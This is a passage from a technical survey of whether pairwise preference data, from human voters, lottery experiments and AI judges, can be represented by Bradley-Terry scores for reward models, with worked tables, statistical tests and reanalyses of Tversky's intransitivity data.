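Table 2 has the larger cycle sum, even though its majorities form a consistent ranking and those of Table 1 form a cycle. A cyclic remainder means that the strengths of preference don't add up, and they can be far from adding up even when every majority agrees with one ranking. Jiang, Lim and colleagues suggest that data with a large remainder may have no reasonable overall ranking, which is too strong for a case like Table 2. Their measure seems to work better as a proportion, since the remainder accounts for all of the squared log-odds in Table 1 and 31% in Table 2.

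The least-squares scores for Table 2, with C at zero, are 1.14 for A and 1.46 for B. They differ slightly from the Bradley-Terry fit because least squares on balanced data ranks responses by average log-odds, while the logistic loss ranks them by average win rate. The two rankings can disagree because raising a win probability from 90% to 99% adds little to an average win rate but more than doubles the log-odds.

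*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) relates the remainder to the loss. If a prediction misses the log-odds by a small amount d, the KL divergence is about p(1 − p)d²/2 nats, where p is the win probability. For a nearly even contest, p(1 − p) is about 1/4, so the divergence is about d²/8. Near even odds, the Bradley-Terry and least-squares fits coincide, and their error is the cyclic remainder. The loss per comparison is therefore about one eighth of the average squared remainder.

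For Table 1 this gives 0.693²/8 = 0.060 nats, or 0.087 bits, against an exact loss of 0.082 bits. For Table 2 it gives 0.097 bits against 0.069, an overestimate of about 40%. The overestimate comes from the contest between B and C, where p(1 − p) is 0.09 instead of the 0.25 the formula assumes. Xing tried the formula on human votes from the evaluation site Chatbot Arena. Across 32 models, the best-fitting scores lost 0.0034 bits per comparison and the formula gave 0.0038, though part of the measured loss is sampling noise.

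The amount of information the scores lose gives little indication of which comparisons are affected. Jiang, Lim and colleagues imagine gourmets who can't settle on an order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. Scores would reliably separate the two groups but would be unreliable within each. A reward model like this could look accurate on most pairs and still rank the best responses poorly, and training concentrates the policy on those responses.

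A preference model can also keep the remainder. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes a model with a Bradley-Terry part and a separate cyclic part, which together can represent tables like these. The drawback is that the model's output is no longer one number per response.

### When a network produces the scores

So far, each response has had its own free score. Reward models can't work this way because the comparisons are too sparse. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) contrast reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, which at the time had 1.7 million votes on 130 models. A typical preference dataset has N/2 comparisons for N responses, but estimating N free scores from random pairs requires a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N.

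Unconstrained scores would also diverge. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that the best-fitting score for an item that wins all its comparisons is infinite. The scores all stay finite only if every group of responses has at least one win against the responses outside it.

A network avoids this because similar texts share information, but the sharing changes what the fit preserves. The pushes no longer have to cancel for each response, only for each parameter. Consider the final layer of a reward model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. At the minimum of the loss (and without any added penalty on the weights), the condition for each weight is

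sum over comparisons of (actual result − predicted probability) × (feature of A − feature of B) = 0

where the result is 1 if A won and 0 if B won. If one of the features were length, the model would correctly predict how much longer the chosen responses are than the rejected ones, on average over the whole dataset. It would not have to predict the win total of any particular response. A network can overrate long answers to one prompt and underrate them on another, as long as the errors balance. The theorem about the closest table still holds, but the network chooses among the tables it can produce, and a kind of prompt that fills more of the dataset has more say in the compromise. The ranking by average win rate is then a tendency and no longer a guarantee.

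Dong and colleagues separate the resulting loss into two parts. One arises when the network's features fail to distinguish responses that judges do distinguish, and the other when no scores fit the preferences that the features do capture. Their opening example has the same probabilities as Table 1. If the network's only feature is one that A and C share, it has to give them equal scores, and the averaged preferences are even, so equal scores for all three responses fit them perfectly. If its features distinguish all three, the preferences form a cycle that no scores can fit. The loss is 0.082 bits per comparison in both cases.

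In experiments on synthetic data and on preferences for jokes and sushi, they often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of features, and they conclude that richer features can hurt. But if the richer set includes the poorer one, a network can give the added features no weight, so the best achievable loss can't go up. Any increase has to come from how the scores were fitted or estimated.

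Because the model shares parameters across responses, the choice of training pairs also affects the scores of responses that nobody compared. Pukdee and colleagues trained a linear layer on fixed features from a Llama model, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, and tested all four versions on prompts from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82.2% accuracy, and training on SHP gave 78.4%. Two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, gave 74.0% and 74.8%, although the models trained on them separated responses by wider score gaps than the SHP model did. The safety-focused pairs contained less information about the differences that mattered in the test. A stronger reward model supplied the test labels, so the test contained no circular preferences that the models could have gotten wrong.

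### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues defend reward models on grounds that don't require accurate probabilities. The purpose of a reward model is to identify good responses. If a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, any scores in the right order lead to the same choice. A reward model may therefore distort every win probability and still serve its purpose, provided it is *order-consistent*, meaning that it orders responses as the true reward does. Sun and colleagues prove that a model that matches nearly all the noisy judgments will, with high probability, also match the true order.

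The proof assumes that a true reward exists and that judges become more reliable as the true gap widens. The data in Table 2 can't satisfy both assumptions. If both held, the majority preferences would imply the true order A, B, C, so the gap between A and C would be wider than the gap between B and C. Judges choose B over C 90% of the time, so they should choose A over C at least as often, but they do so only 60% of the time. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply, and the fitted scores put B above A.

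Another ranking does better than the fitted one on the measure that Sun and colleagues propose. The order A, B, C agrees with 70% of the judgments in Table 2, while the fitted order B, A, C agrees with 63%. Minimizing the logistic loss doesn't produce the better order because scores in that order would have to predict that A beats C too often or that B beats C too rarely.

Sun and colleagues suggest an alternative to Bradley-Terry: train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response, taken by itself, won or lost, and use its log-odds as the score. With balanced data and a free score for each response, this gives 0.41 for A, 0.62 for B and −1.10 for C in Table 2. B comes first again because the classifier estimates each response's win rate directly. Their experiments, more than 12,000 runs, used existing reward models in place of human annotators, so the true reward was always a single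 number. The results therefore can't show how either method performs on preferences like those in Table 2.

Whether B should rank first depends on what the score is for. Against an opponent picked at random from the other two responses, B wins 65% of the time and A wins 60%, so B is the better choice for someone who cares about the typical alternative, while A is better for someone who wants a response that no other is preferred to more than half the time. Bradley-Terry fitting on balanced data ranks B first even if nobody has decided which of these criteria the score should reflect.

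Which response is best also depends on how the table arose. Xing gives an example with almost the same numbers, log-odds of 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0, in which A really is the best response. A's advantages are hard for a hurried judge to notice, while C's faults are obvious next to B. Groups of judges with different tastes could produce similar figures, and then there might be no single best response. Xing proves that win probabilities alone can't separate the true reward from how attentive the judges were and the defaults they fell back on, so collecting more of the same comparisons would not show which explanation is right.

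The optimal policy in reinforcement learning depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order, and on the penalty strength β. If the reference model writes A, B and C equally often and β is 1, the optimal policy for the scores fitted to Table 2 writes A 40% of the time, B 46% and C 14%. If β is 0.1, it writes B 81% of the time and A 19%, even though judges prefer A when they compare the two directly.

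The gaps between scores also affect how fast the policy learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) compares a reward model that orders every pair correctly with one that gets most pairs wrong but correctly places one good response above the worse ones. The inaccurate model can improve the policy faster, because the policy learns little when its usual responses get almost equal scores, even if their order is perfect. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that ranking accuracy often correlates poorly with a language model's performance after RLHF, and proposes accuracy measures that count harmful misorderings more heavily than harmless ones. Across three model families, these measures usually correlated better with performance, but the correlation was still weak in some cases.

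## Testing whether one score fits and measuring the loss

Before training a model, a researcher can check whether any set of scores fits the judgments. The oldest check needs only one judgment per pair, but it tests only whether a judge has any order of preference, which is a weaker condition than Bradley-Terry. Tests of Bradley-Terry need repeated judgments and at least one closed loop of comparisons, and most preference datasets have neither.

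### Counting circular triads

In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting *circular triads*, sets of three items in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Their method applies when one judge compares every pair among n items once, without ties. Any set of three that isn't circular contains exactly one item that beats the other two. An item with w wins therefore accounts for w(w − 1)/2 of the non-circular sets, and the number of circular triads is

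T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum over items of w(w − 1)/2

The largest possible count, T_max, is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. The *coefficient of consistence* compares the two:

ζ = 1 − T/T_max

It equals 1 when there are no circular triads and 0 when there are as many as possible.

Kendall and Babington Smith gave the example of a dog choosing between six foods. The University of Tübingen's *Number of circular triads and coefficient of consistency*, a manual page for statistical software, reprints the data.

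**Table 5: a dog's choices among six foods**

| Food | Preferred to | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Meat | biscuit, chocolate, pear, cheese | 4 |
| Chocolate | biscuit, apple, pear, cheese | 4 |
| Biscuit | apple, pear | 2 |
| Pear | apple, cheese | 2 |
| Cheese | biscuit, apple | 2 |
| Apple | meat | 1 |

Six foods form 20 sets of three. From the win counts, 6 + 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 15 of these sets are transitive, so the other 5 are circular triads. The maximum possible is 8, so ζ is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. A dog choosing at random would also average 5 circular triads, because two of the eight possible outcomes for each set of three are circular. The probability of 5 or fewer by chance is 0.51, so these choices are not evidence that the dog had an order of preference.

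That conclusion depends heavily on one choice. Four of the five circular triads include the dog's preference for apple over meat. If the dog had chosen meat, there would be one circular triad, ζ would be 0.875, and the probability of getting so few by chance would be about 0.05. The dog made each choice only once, so we can't tell whether it preferred apple to meat or was distracted.

The test also needs a fairly large set of items. Random choices among three items avoid a cycle 75% of the time, so consistency in a set that small is weak evidence. Random choices are perfectly consistent 11.7% of the time with five items and 2.2% with six. One judge's perfectly consistent choices are therefore significant at the usual 5% level only if the set has at least six items.

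A count of circular triads is weak evidence about whether Bradley-Terry fits, because the model predicts some. If three responses have equal scores, three independent judgments, one per pair, will be circular a quarter of the time. If the win probabilities are 80%, 80% and 94%, as Bradley-Terry allows, the judgments will be circular 7.5% of the time. A low count may only mean that the scores are far apart.

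The direction of the cycles is more informative. The probability that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is the product of three win probabilities, and the probability of the opposite cycle is the product of the three corresponding loss probabilities. The ratio of the first to the second is the product of the odds around the loop, or e to the power of the cycle sum. Bradley-Terry requires a cycle sum of zero, so it predicts that the two directions are equally common.

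### Testing the cycle sum

The majorities in Table 2 rank A over B over C, so they contain no circular triads (T = 0, ζ = 1). Bradley-Terry still fails, because the cycle sum is about 2.2 instead of 0. If a judge with these win probabilities compares each pair once, the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A occurs 21.6% of the time and the opposite cycle 2.4%. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores predict about 9.3% for each cycle.

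To test a cycle sum, a researcher estimates the log-odds of each pair from repeated judgments and adds them around the cycle. If one response in a pair wins every sampled comparison, the estimated log-odds are infinite. A common remedy, which Xing uses, is to estimate the win probability as (wins + ½)/(comparisons + 1). The variance of the estimated log-odds for a pair with win probability p and k comparisons is about 1/[kp(1 − p)], and the variance of the cycle sum is the sum of the variances for its pairs.

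With 32 judgments per pair, the standard error of the cycle sum for Table 2 is about 0.78. A cycle sum of 2.2 is then 2.8 standard errors from zero, so a test at the 5% level would detect it in roughly 80% of samples. Detecting a cycle sum of 0.2 among nearly even pairs with the same reliability would take about 2,350 judgments per pair.

Larger sets contain many overlapping loops, so testing each one separately would count the same evidence several times. In a set where comparisons connect all the responses, the number of independent loops is

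pairs compared − responses + 1

A likelihood-ratio test checks all the loops at once. Its statistic, the *deviance*, is twice the number of judgments times the average KL divergence, in nats, between the observed win rates and the fitted probabilities. If Bradley-Terry holds and each pair has many judgments, the deviance is on average about equal to the number of independent loops. A much larger value is evidence against the model.

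### Makur and Singh's tests

The usual approximations for the deviance become unreliable when each pair has only a few judgments. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, developed a test that works with as few as two per pair, provided there are enough items. (Bradley-Terry-Luce is another name for the same model.)

Makur and Singh's test uses a random walk over the responses. At each step, the walker picks an opponent to the current response at random and moves there with the probability that the opponent wins. Over time, the walker spends more time on strong responses. They show that a preference table follows Bradley-Terry exactly when, in the long run, the walker moves between every pair equally often in both directions. The walker's share of time on each response is then proportional to e^score.

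In Table 2, the walker spends 3/7 of the time on A, 3/7 on B and 1/7 on C. Over a period with 30 chances to move from A to B and 30 to move from B to A, the walker moves from A to B 12 times and back 18 times. In the same period, it moves from A to C 12 times and back 6 times, and from C to B 9 times and back 3 times. Each pair has a surplus of 6 moves in one direction, and these surpluses circulate from B to A to C and back to B, which no set of scores can produce.

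The test estimates these time shares from the data and measures how far each pair is from balance. Writing s(A) for A's share of the time and p for the probability that A beats B, the imbalance is

[s(A) + s(B)] × p − s(A)

which is zero for every pair under Bradley-Terry. The test squares the imbalances and adds them up. Simply squaring an observed win rate would exaggerate the misfit, since random error makes squares larger on average. Makur and Singh instead estimate p² by the proportion of pairs of judgments in which A won both, so only pairs with at least two comparisons contribute.

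They also work out how small a deviation a test can detect. They measure the deviation, up to a constant factor, as the root-mean-square difference between the true win probabilities and the nearest Bradley-Terry table. The *critical threshold* is the smallest deviation at which some test can keep its worst-case rates of false alarms and misses to a total of one half. When judges compare every pair of n responses k times, this threshold is proportional to

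1 / √(nk)

The test achieves this rate, and no test can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Quadrupling the number of responses or the number of comparisons per pair halves the smallest deviation it can detect. The result assumes that no win probability is too close to 0 or 1.

The theory does not specify the constant. In practice, Makur and Singh generate many artificial datasets from random Bradley-Terry models, with the same number of comparisons per pair as the real data. They reject the Bradley-Terry model if the real data's statistic exceeds 95% of the statistics from the artificial datasets.

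A deviation of about the detectable size can change a ranking. Makur and Singh construct tables within a distance proportional to 1/√n of Bradley-Terry in which two items rank in one order by the walker's time shares and in the opposite order by average win rate. One item loses 58% of its comparisons with half of the others. The second loses nearly all of its comparisons with 8% of the others and is even with the rest. The second item's average win rate is slightly higher, but the walker spends less time on it. The average deviation is small because every comparison that doesn't involve these two items is even.

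This instability is less worrying for reward models because the two items' average win rates in the construction differ by only 0.01/n, so the reversal affects a near tie. The reversal also occurs in the walker's ranking. But minimizing the logistic loss on balanced data, with a free score for each response, always ranks responses by average win rate. In Table 2, the walker spends equal time on A and B, while the logistic loss ranks B first.

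### Trying a different curve

A failed test might mean that the logistic curve is wrong and another curve would fit. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, extend the test to any model in which the win probability is a chosen increasing function of the difference between two scores. These models include Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's Case V, which uses a normal curve.

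The new test splits the comparisons for each pair in half. It fits scores to one half, then sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the win rates in the other half, with the same correction for random error. A pair needs at least three comparisons to contribute. The test again detects deviations proportional to 1/√(nk), a rate known to be the best possible when judges compare every pair. For sparser designs, such as a single ring of comparisons, the proven limits are lower, so a more sensitive test might exist.

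No increasing curve can fit Table 2. Since A beats B, such a curve would predict that A beats C more often than B does, but in the table A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time.

Makur and Singh applied the test to votes from the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, now better known as Chatbot Arena. They started with the 5 language models that appeared most often and added two at a time, up to 21. For each set, they computed the statistic on many random splits of the data. It exceeded the threshold in about 10% of splits for small sets and about 60% for the set of 21. The results were similar for the normal and logistic curves, as expected given how closely the two curves agree.

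Makur and Singh conclude that groups of about nine models are suitable for a single rating scale. The evidence for this number is weak, because a test on a larger set can detect smaller deviations. Scores might fit 9 models no better than 21, but the test might detect the misfit only in the larger set. Their data also recorded which response was shown first. Statistical models based only on score gaps have no term for order, so a habit of favoring one position would count as misfit even if the preferences were perfectly consistent.

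### Why most preference datasets cannot be tested

A typical preference dataset has two responses and one comparison per prompt, so each prompt has 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 independent loops. For any win probability, some pair of scores reproduces it, so no result could count against Bradley-Terry. A thousand labels for the pair would estimate its win probability very well but still wouldn't test the model. Adding prompts doesn't help either, since judges don't compare responses to different prompts.

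Comparing every pair among three responses gives one independent loop for testing whether a single score fits, and comparing every pair among four gives three. Rankings of four responses cover enough pairs, but they can't provide this evidence because a ranking can't contain a cycle. Each pair also needs repeated judgments. With only one judgment per pair, the preferences among any three responses either form a cycle or don't, and Bradley-Terry allows both.

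A weak test is still possible when a dataset has three responses per prompt and a single independent judgment on each pair. Under Bradley-Terry, the two directions of a cycle are equally likely, and their combined probability can't exceed 25%. Bradley-Terry therefore doesn't fit a large dataset if clearly more than a quarter of its sets are circular. The preferences in Table 1 would fail this test, with a rate of 33%, but those in Table 2 would pass, with 24%.

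A better design repeats each comparison. A loop as inconsistent as the one in Table 2 would require about 96 judgments on a single prompt, based on the earlier calculation. Makur and Singh's 2025 test also works when the comparisons fall into unconnected groups, so a researcher could combine many prompts, each with three or more responses and several judgments per pair. The test would then show whether scores fit the dataset as a whole, but not which prompts they fit badly.

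### The Chatbot Arena votes

Public leaderboards are easier to test because they compare the same language models many times. Xing used a release of 57,477 Chatbot Arena contests between 64 models. Xing removed the ties (31% of the contests), kept the pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, and then kept the largest group of models connected by those pairs. This left 32 models, 74 of the 496 possible pairs and 15,001 votes, or about 200 per pair. These pairs form 74 − 32 + 1 = 43 independent loops.

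Xing calculated the *cyclic share*, the proportion of the weighted squared log-odds that belongs to the cyclic remainder. It came to 4.2%, compared with 31% for Table 2 and 100% for Table 1.

Random error produces a cyclic share above zero even when Bradley-Terry is exactly right, so Xing estimated its contribution with a *parametric bootstrap*. This method fits Bradley-Terry to the real votes, then uses the fitted win probabilities to generate the same number of artificial votes for each pair. Any cyclic share in the artificial votes is due to chance. Across 2,000 repetitions, it averaged 2.5% and was below 3.5% in 95% of them. The cyclic share in the real data was 4.2%, which gave a p-value of 0.008.

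The likelihood-ratio test led to the same conclusion. The deviance was 70.6, compared with an expected value of about 43, and its bootstrap p-value was 0.007.

The deviance also gives the amount of information that the scores lose. Dividing it by twice the number of votes and converting to bits gives

70.6 / (2 × 15,001 × ln 2) = 0.0034 bits per comparison

More than half of the measured loss is random error. Subtracting the expected 43 from the deviance leaves 27.6, or about 0.0013 bits per comparison.

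A loss of 0.0013 bits is about what a model would incur by predicting 50% when one side wins 52% of the time. The loss in Table 2 is about 50 times as large. With a loss of 0.0013 bits, the scores retain nearly all the predictable variation in the votes, which is roughly 0.09 bits per comparison by the approximation that relates squared log-odds to bits.

The p-value can be low even though the loss is small because the p-value also depends on the number of votes. If the loss per comparison stays constant, the excess deviance grows in proportion to the number of votes, while the standard deviation of the deviance stays at around 9. The excess of 27.6 is about three standard deviations. With a quarter of the votes, it would have been about 7, too little to detect. A large enough dataset will reject Bradley-Terry for almost any real preferences, so the loss in bits per comparison is a better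 guide to whether the misfit matters.

The result also depends somewhat on how Xing prepared the data. Requiring at least 50 votes per pair gave a p-value of 0.046, and requiring 200 gave 0.008. Counting each tie as half a win for each side raised the p-value to 0.06, and when some pairs with few comparisons were also added, the excess was no longer significant. Dropping ties can exaggerate score gaps, so the test that counts them deserves some weight, though Xing argues that ties are mostly uninformative and dilute the evidence.

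When Xing separated the votes by subject, the cyclic share was 8.1% for coding prompts, where chance alone would give 4.5% (p = 0.088). It was 4.1% for creative prompts, where chance would give 2.9%, and no higher than chance for mathematics. None of these groups had enough votes for a firm result. Xing suspects that voters' limited attention causes the cycles, especially for hard-to-judge coding answers, but the study doesn't establish a cause.

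### What averages over prompts conceal

The Chatbot Arena figures describe language models averaged over many prompts. A reward model scores individual responses to one prompt, where the loss could be much larger or smaller.

Averaging over prompts can hide cycles. Suppose the responses from three models have the circular preferences of Table 1 on half of the prompts and the reverse cycle on the other half. Each model then beats each of the others exactly half the time overall. A leaderboard would show no cyclic share and no loss, but scores for the individual responses would still lose 0.082 bits per comparison on every prompt.

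Averaging over prompts can also create cycles. Suppose voters always rank the responses A, B, C on a third of the prompts, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Overall, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, as in Table 1. A leaderboard would show a 100% cyclic share, although each prompt has a clear ranking and a reward model could represent all of them.

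Real prompts probably produce both effects. If cycles among individual responses run in different directions, most will cancel when averaged across thousands of prompts. Xing's 0.0013 bits therefore estimates what a leaderboard loses by giving each language model one rating, and it sets no upper or lower limit on what a reward model loses by giving each response one score.

### Cycles in AI judgments

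AI judges can compare every pair in a set cheaply, so their cycles have been measured more often. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three language models as judges of long answers to questions. Each judge picked the better of two answers to the same question, and the researchers took the majority of three verdicts for each pair. GPT-4o's verdicts formed a cycle in 4.7% of sets of three answers, Llama 4 Scout's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's in 15.3%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

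The chance baseline for these percentages may be 33% rather than 25%. Jahan and colleagues treat a set as untestable if the same answer wins the first two comparisons, since the third comparison can't then complete a cycle. If they excluded such sets from the count, a judge choosing at random would produce cycles in a third of the rest. All three judges were more consistent than chance on either baseline, but their rates may not be comparable with those from studies that count every set of three.

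*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) reports a trend toward fewer cycles. The researchers offered 20 language models pairs of questions and had each model choose one to answer. The models were choosing tasks rather than judging responses, but the design suits a test for cycles. The 200 questions formed 20 groups of ten, and each model chose one question from each of the 45 pairs in every group, which gives 36 independent loops per group.

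More capable models made fewer circular choices. The correlation between a standard index of capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67 (p < 0.01). More capable models also expressed stronger preferences, with a correlation of 0.51. Bradley-Terry predicts fewer cycles when preferences are stronger, so part of the drop in cycles may reflect wider gaps between scores rather than a better fit.

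### Cycles that come from position

Presentation order alone can produce circular verdicts. A judge that always picks the first response it sees will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A if the pairs are shown in those orders. If the researcher randomizes the order within each pair, this judge produces cycles in 25% of such triples, the same rate as a judge that chooses at random.

Some language models come close to this. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues estimated position bias by adding a constant to the Bradley-Terry formula:

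log-odds of choosing A when A comes first = r(A) − r(B) + α

For the choices between questions, Llama 3.3 70B had an α equivalent to 483 Elo points, which gives the first of two equally attractive options odds of about 16 to 1. The bias averaged 230 points in models that answered without a reasoning stage and 94 points in those that could reason first. With equally attractive options, biases of these sizes mean choosing the favored position 79% and 63% of the time.

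The researchers removed this bias from their scores but not from their cycle counts. When they excluded the models with biases of 200 points or more, 14 remained, and the correlation between capability and cycles weakened to −0.60 (p = 0.02). The correlation between the models' ranks, which is less sensitive to extreme values, was −0.43 and no longer significant. In a similar experiment with professional tasks, excluding the biased models left a correlation of only −0.25 (p = 0.42). With the most biased models excluded, there is therefore only modest evidence that capability itself reduces cycles.

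The results from Jahan and colleagues are consistent with this. When they reversed the order of the answers, accuracy fell by about two percentage points for Gemini and Llama, the judges with more cycles, but changed by only half a point for GPT-4o. However, accuracy can understate the effect of order, because changes from right to wrong can cancel changes from wrong to right. Three judges are also too few to establish a pattern.

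Wang, Lobanova and colleagues argue that circular choices are incoherent whether or not position causes them. The cause matters when fitting a reward model because position bias is easy to correct. A developer can show each pair in both orders and average the results, or include α in the model. Cycles that remain after correction are evidence of a problem with the scores themselves.

### What cleaning does to later tests

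Developers often remove inconsistent labels before training, as Skywork did on a large scale for Skywork-Reward-V2, its 2025 family of reward models. This cleaning can remove real mistakes and improve a reward model, but it also removes the evidence that these tests are designed to detect.

If the filter keeps only the labels that agree with some reward model's scores, every remaining label favors the higher-scoring response. The filtered data then can't contain a cycle, whatever the original judges preferred, because a cycle would require some response to score higher than itself. Suppose a developer filters equal numbers of judgments on the three pairs in Table 2 with the best-fitting scores, which rank B first, A second and C third. The filter discards 37% of the judgments, including the 60% between A and B that favored A. In the remaining data, B beats A every time, and a test would find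 a perfectly consistent order.

Even a filter that removes only the circular sets makes the fit look better than it is. If judges with the win probabilities in Table 2 produce many sets, comparing each pair once per set, 24% of the sets are circular. Deleting them lowers A's win probability against B from 60% to 51% and raises its win probability against C from 60% to 76%. The cycle sum drops from 2.20 to 1.08, so about half of the inconsistency disappears from the data even though the judges' preferences haven't changed.

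Benchmarks have the same problem. If their makers keep only the pairs on which a reward model or a panel of judges agrees, a reward model can reach high accuracy without being tested on the comparisons that scores represent badly. A developer who wants to measure the loss should therefore set aside a random sample of the original labels before cleaning the data, and run the tests on that sample.

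## Whether one person's preferences form a consistent order

The tests above can show that no set of scores fits the judgments, but not why. One possible reason is that individual judges really have circular preferences. Psychologists have debated this for more than fifty years, mostly using studies of choices between small lotteries. They call preferences *transitive* if a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

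### Tversky's experiment

The argument goes back to an experiment in Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), which used five lotteries, a to e. Lottery a gave a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later lottery raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so e gave an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. Cards showed the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to see. Tversky expected some people to ignore these differences and choose the larger prize when comparing neighboring lotteries, but to choose e over a because the difference in chance was obvious.

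Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a pretest, and the eight who chose in this way came back for five weekly sessions. They judged each of the ten pairs 20 times in total, with other lotteries mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Six students' majority choices contained a cycle. Participant 3, for example, chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 80% of the time, and e over a 75% of the time. Tversky reported statistically significant violations of transitivity for five of the eight. In interviews afterward, the students said they were almost certain their preferences were transitive.

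Tversky designed the lotteries around a threshold rule called a *lexicographic semiorder*. A person using this rule first compares the options on the more important attribute and chooses by it if the difference exceeds some threshold. Otherwise, they choose by the other attribute. Someone who ignores differences of up to 2/24 in the chance of winning will choose a over c and c over e for the larger prize, but e over a for the better chance.

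The threshold rule is an extreme case of Tversky's *additive difference model*, in which a person compares two options one attribute at a time and adds up the advantages. Option A is preferred to B if

φ₁(A's lead on attribute 1) + φ₂(A's lead on attribute 2) + … > 0

Each function φ turns a positive difference into an advantage and a negative difference of the same size into an equal disadvantage. Preferences can form a cycle even if the person takes every attribute into account. Suppose three answers score 0, 1 and 2 for accuracy and 3, 1.5 and 0 for tone, and the person squares differences in accuracy but leaves differences in tone unchanged. The first answer beats the second by 1.5 to 1, the second beats the third by the same margin, and the third beats the first by 4 to 3.

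Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this model guarantees transitive preferences only if every φ is a straight line. The sum then splits into a separate total for each option, and that total is the option's score. So if judges compare responses quality by quality and give large differences more or less than their proportional weight, their preferences will form a cycle over some possible set of responses.

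### Two definitions of consistency

People often change their answers when they see the same pair again, so a test of transitivity has to use probabilities. Tversky used *weak stochastic transitivity*, which requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Participant 3's choices and the data in Table 1 both violate this condition.

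In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue that this is the wrong condition. In their example, an advisor meets a student three times a week, teaches in a different building each of those days, and always picks the nearer of two meeting places. From nearest to farthest, the places rank A, B, C on Monday, B, C, A on Wednesday and C, A, B on Friday. Over many weeks, the advisor's choices match Table 1, as did the earlier averages over prompts with different rankings, but the advisor's preferences are transitive on every day.

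Regenwetter and colleagues therefore propose a *mixture model*, in which a person always chooses according to some consistent order but the order can change from one choice to the next. For three options, such a mixture exists exactly when the win probabilities satisfy the *triangle inequality*:

1 ≤ P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) + P(C beats A) ≤ 2

In any consistent order, either one or two of these three preferences hold, so their probabilities must add up to between 1 and 2. They add up to exactly 2 in Table 1, the maximum, and to 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.9 in Table 2. A person could produce Table 2 by using the order A > B > C 50% of the time, B > C > A 30%, B > A > C 10%, and C > A > B 10%. No Bradley-Terry scores reproduce either table, but neither table requires a person to have a circular preference at any moment.

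The two conditions are independent. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a second advisor, who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. These choices have a clear majority order, but the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A add up to 2.1, and no mixture of consistent orders can exceed 2. Bradley-Terry is stricter, and any table that fits it satisfies both conditions.

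### The reanalyses of Tversky's data

In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in Tversky's significance test. Tversky had used the ordinary chi-squared distribution, which suits models that fix probabilities at particular values. But weak stochastic transitivity only restricts them to ranges, so the test statistic follows a weighted mix of chi-squared distributions. With this correction, only one of the eight students violated the condition significantly. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, used more accurate methods and found three.

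Regenwetter and colleagues tested the same data against the triangle inequality. Six students' choices fell outside the permitted range, but only Participant 3's did so significantly. (Participant 6 had a p-value of 0.05, which Ranyard and colleagues count as a second violation.) Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 people and no pretest, again collecting 20 judgments per pair. They used three sets of lotteries: an updated version of Tversky's, a set with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as coffees and movie rentals. Two of the 54 results were significant, both from the same person. Chance alone would produce two or three at the 5% level, and they concluded that preferences are generally transitive.

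Their test has limited power against mild violations. It rejected 77% of simulated datasets based on random tables that no mixture could produce, but a real person's choices may be much closer to transitive than these tables were.

In *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014) used *Bayes factors* instead of p-values. A Bayes factor is the average probability of the observed choices under one model divided by their average probability under another, where each average is taken over all the win probabilities that the model allows. They compared each condition with a model that allows any win probabilities, and found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of Tversky's eight students and against the triangle inequality for three. Ranyard and colleagues recalculated these figures and reported them alongside the p-values.

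**Table 6: two kinds of test on Tversky's eight participants**

| Participant | Weak stochastic transitivity: p-value | Bayes factor | Triangle inequality: p-value | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | < 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 2.76 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | < 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2.10 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | < 0.01 |
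| 7 | 0.46 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 16.48 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 6.67 | 1.00 | 18.24 |

A Bayes factor below 1 is evidence against the condition being tested. For Participant 1, the two methods lead to different conclusions about the triangle inequality. The p-value of 0.34 gives no reason to reject it, but by the Bayes factor, the choices are ten times as probable without the restriction as with it.

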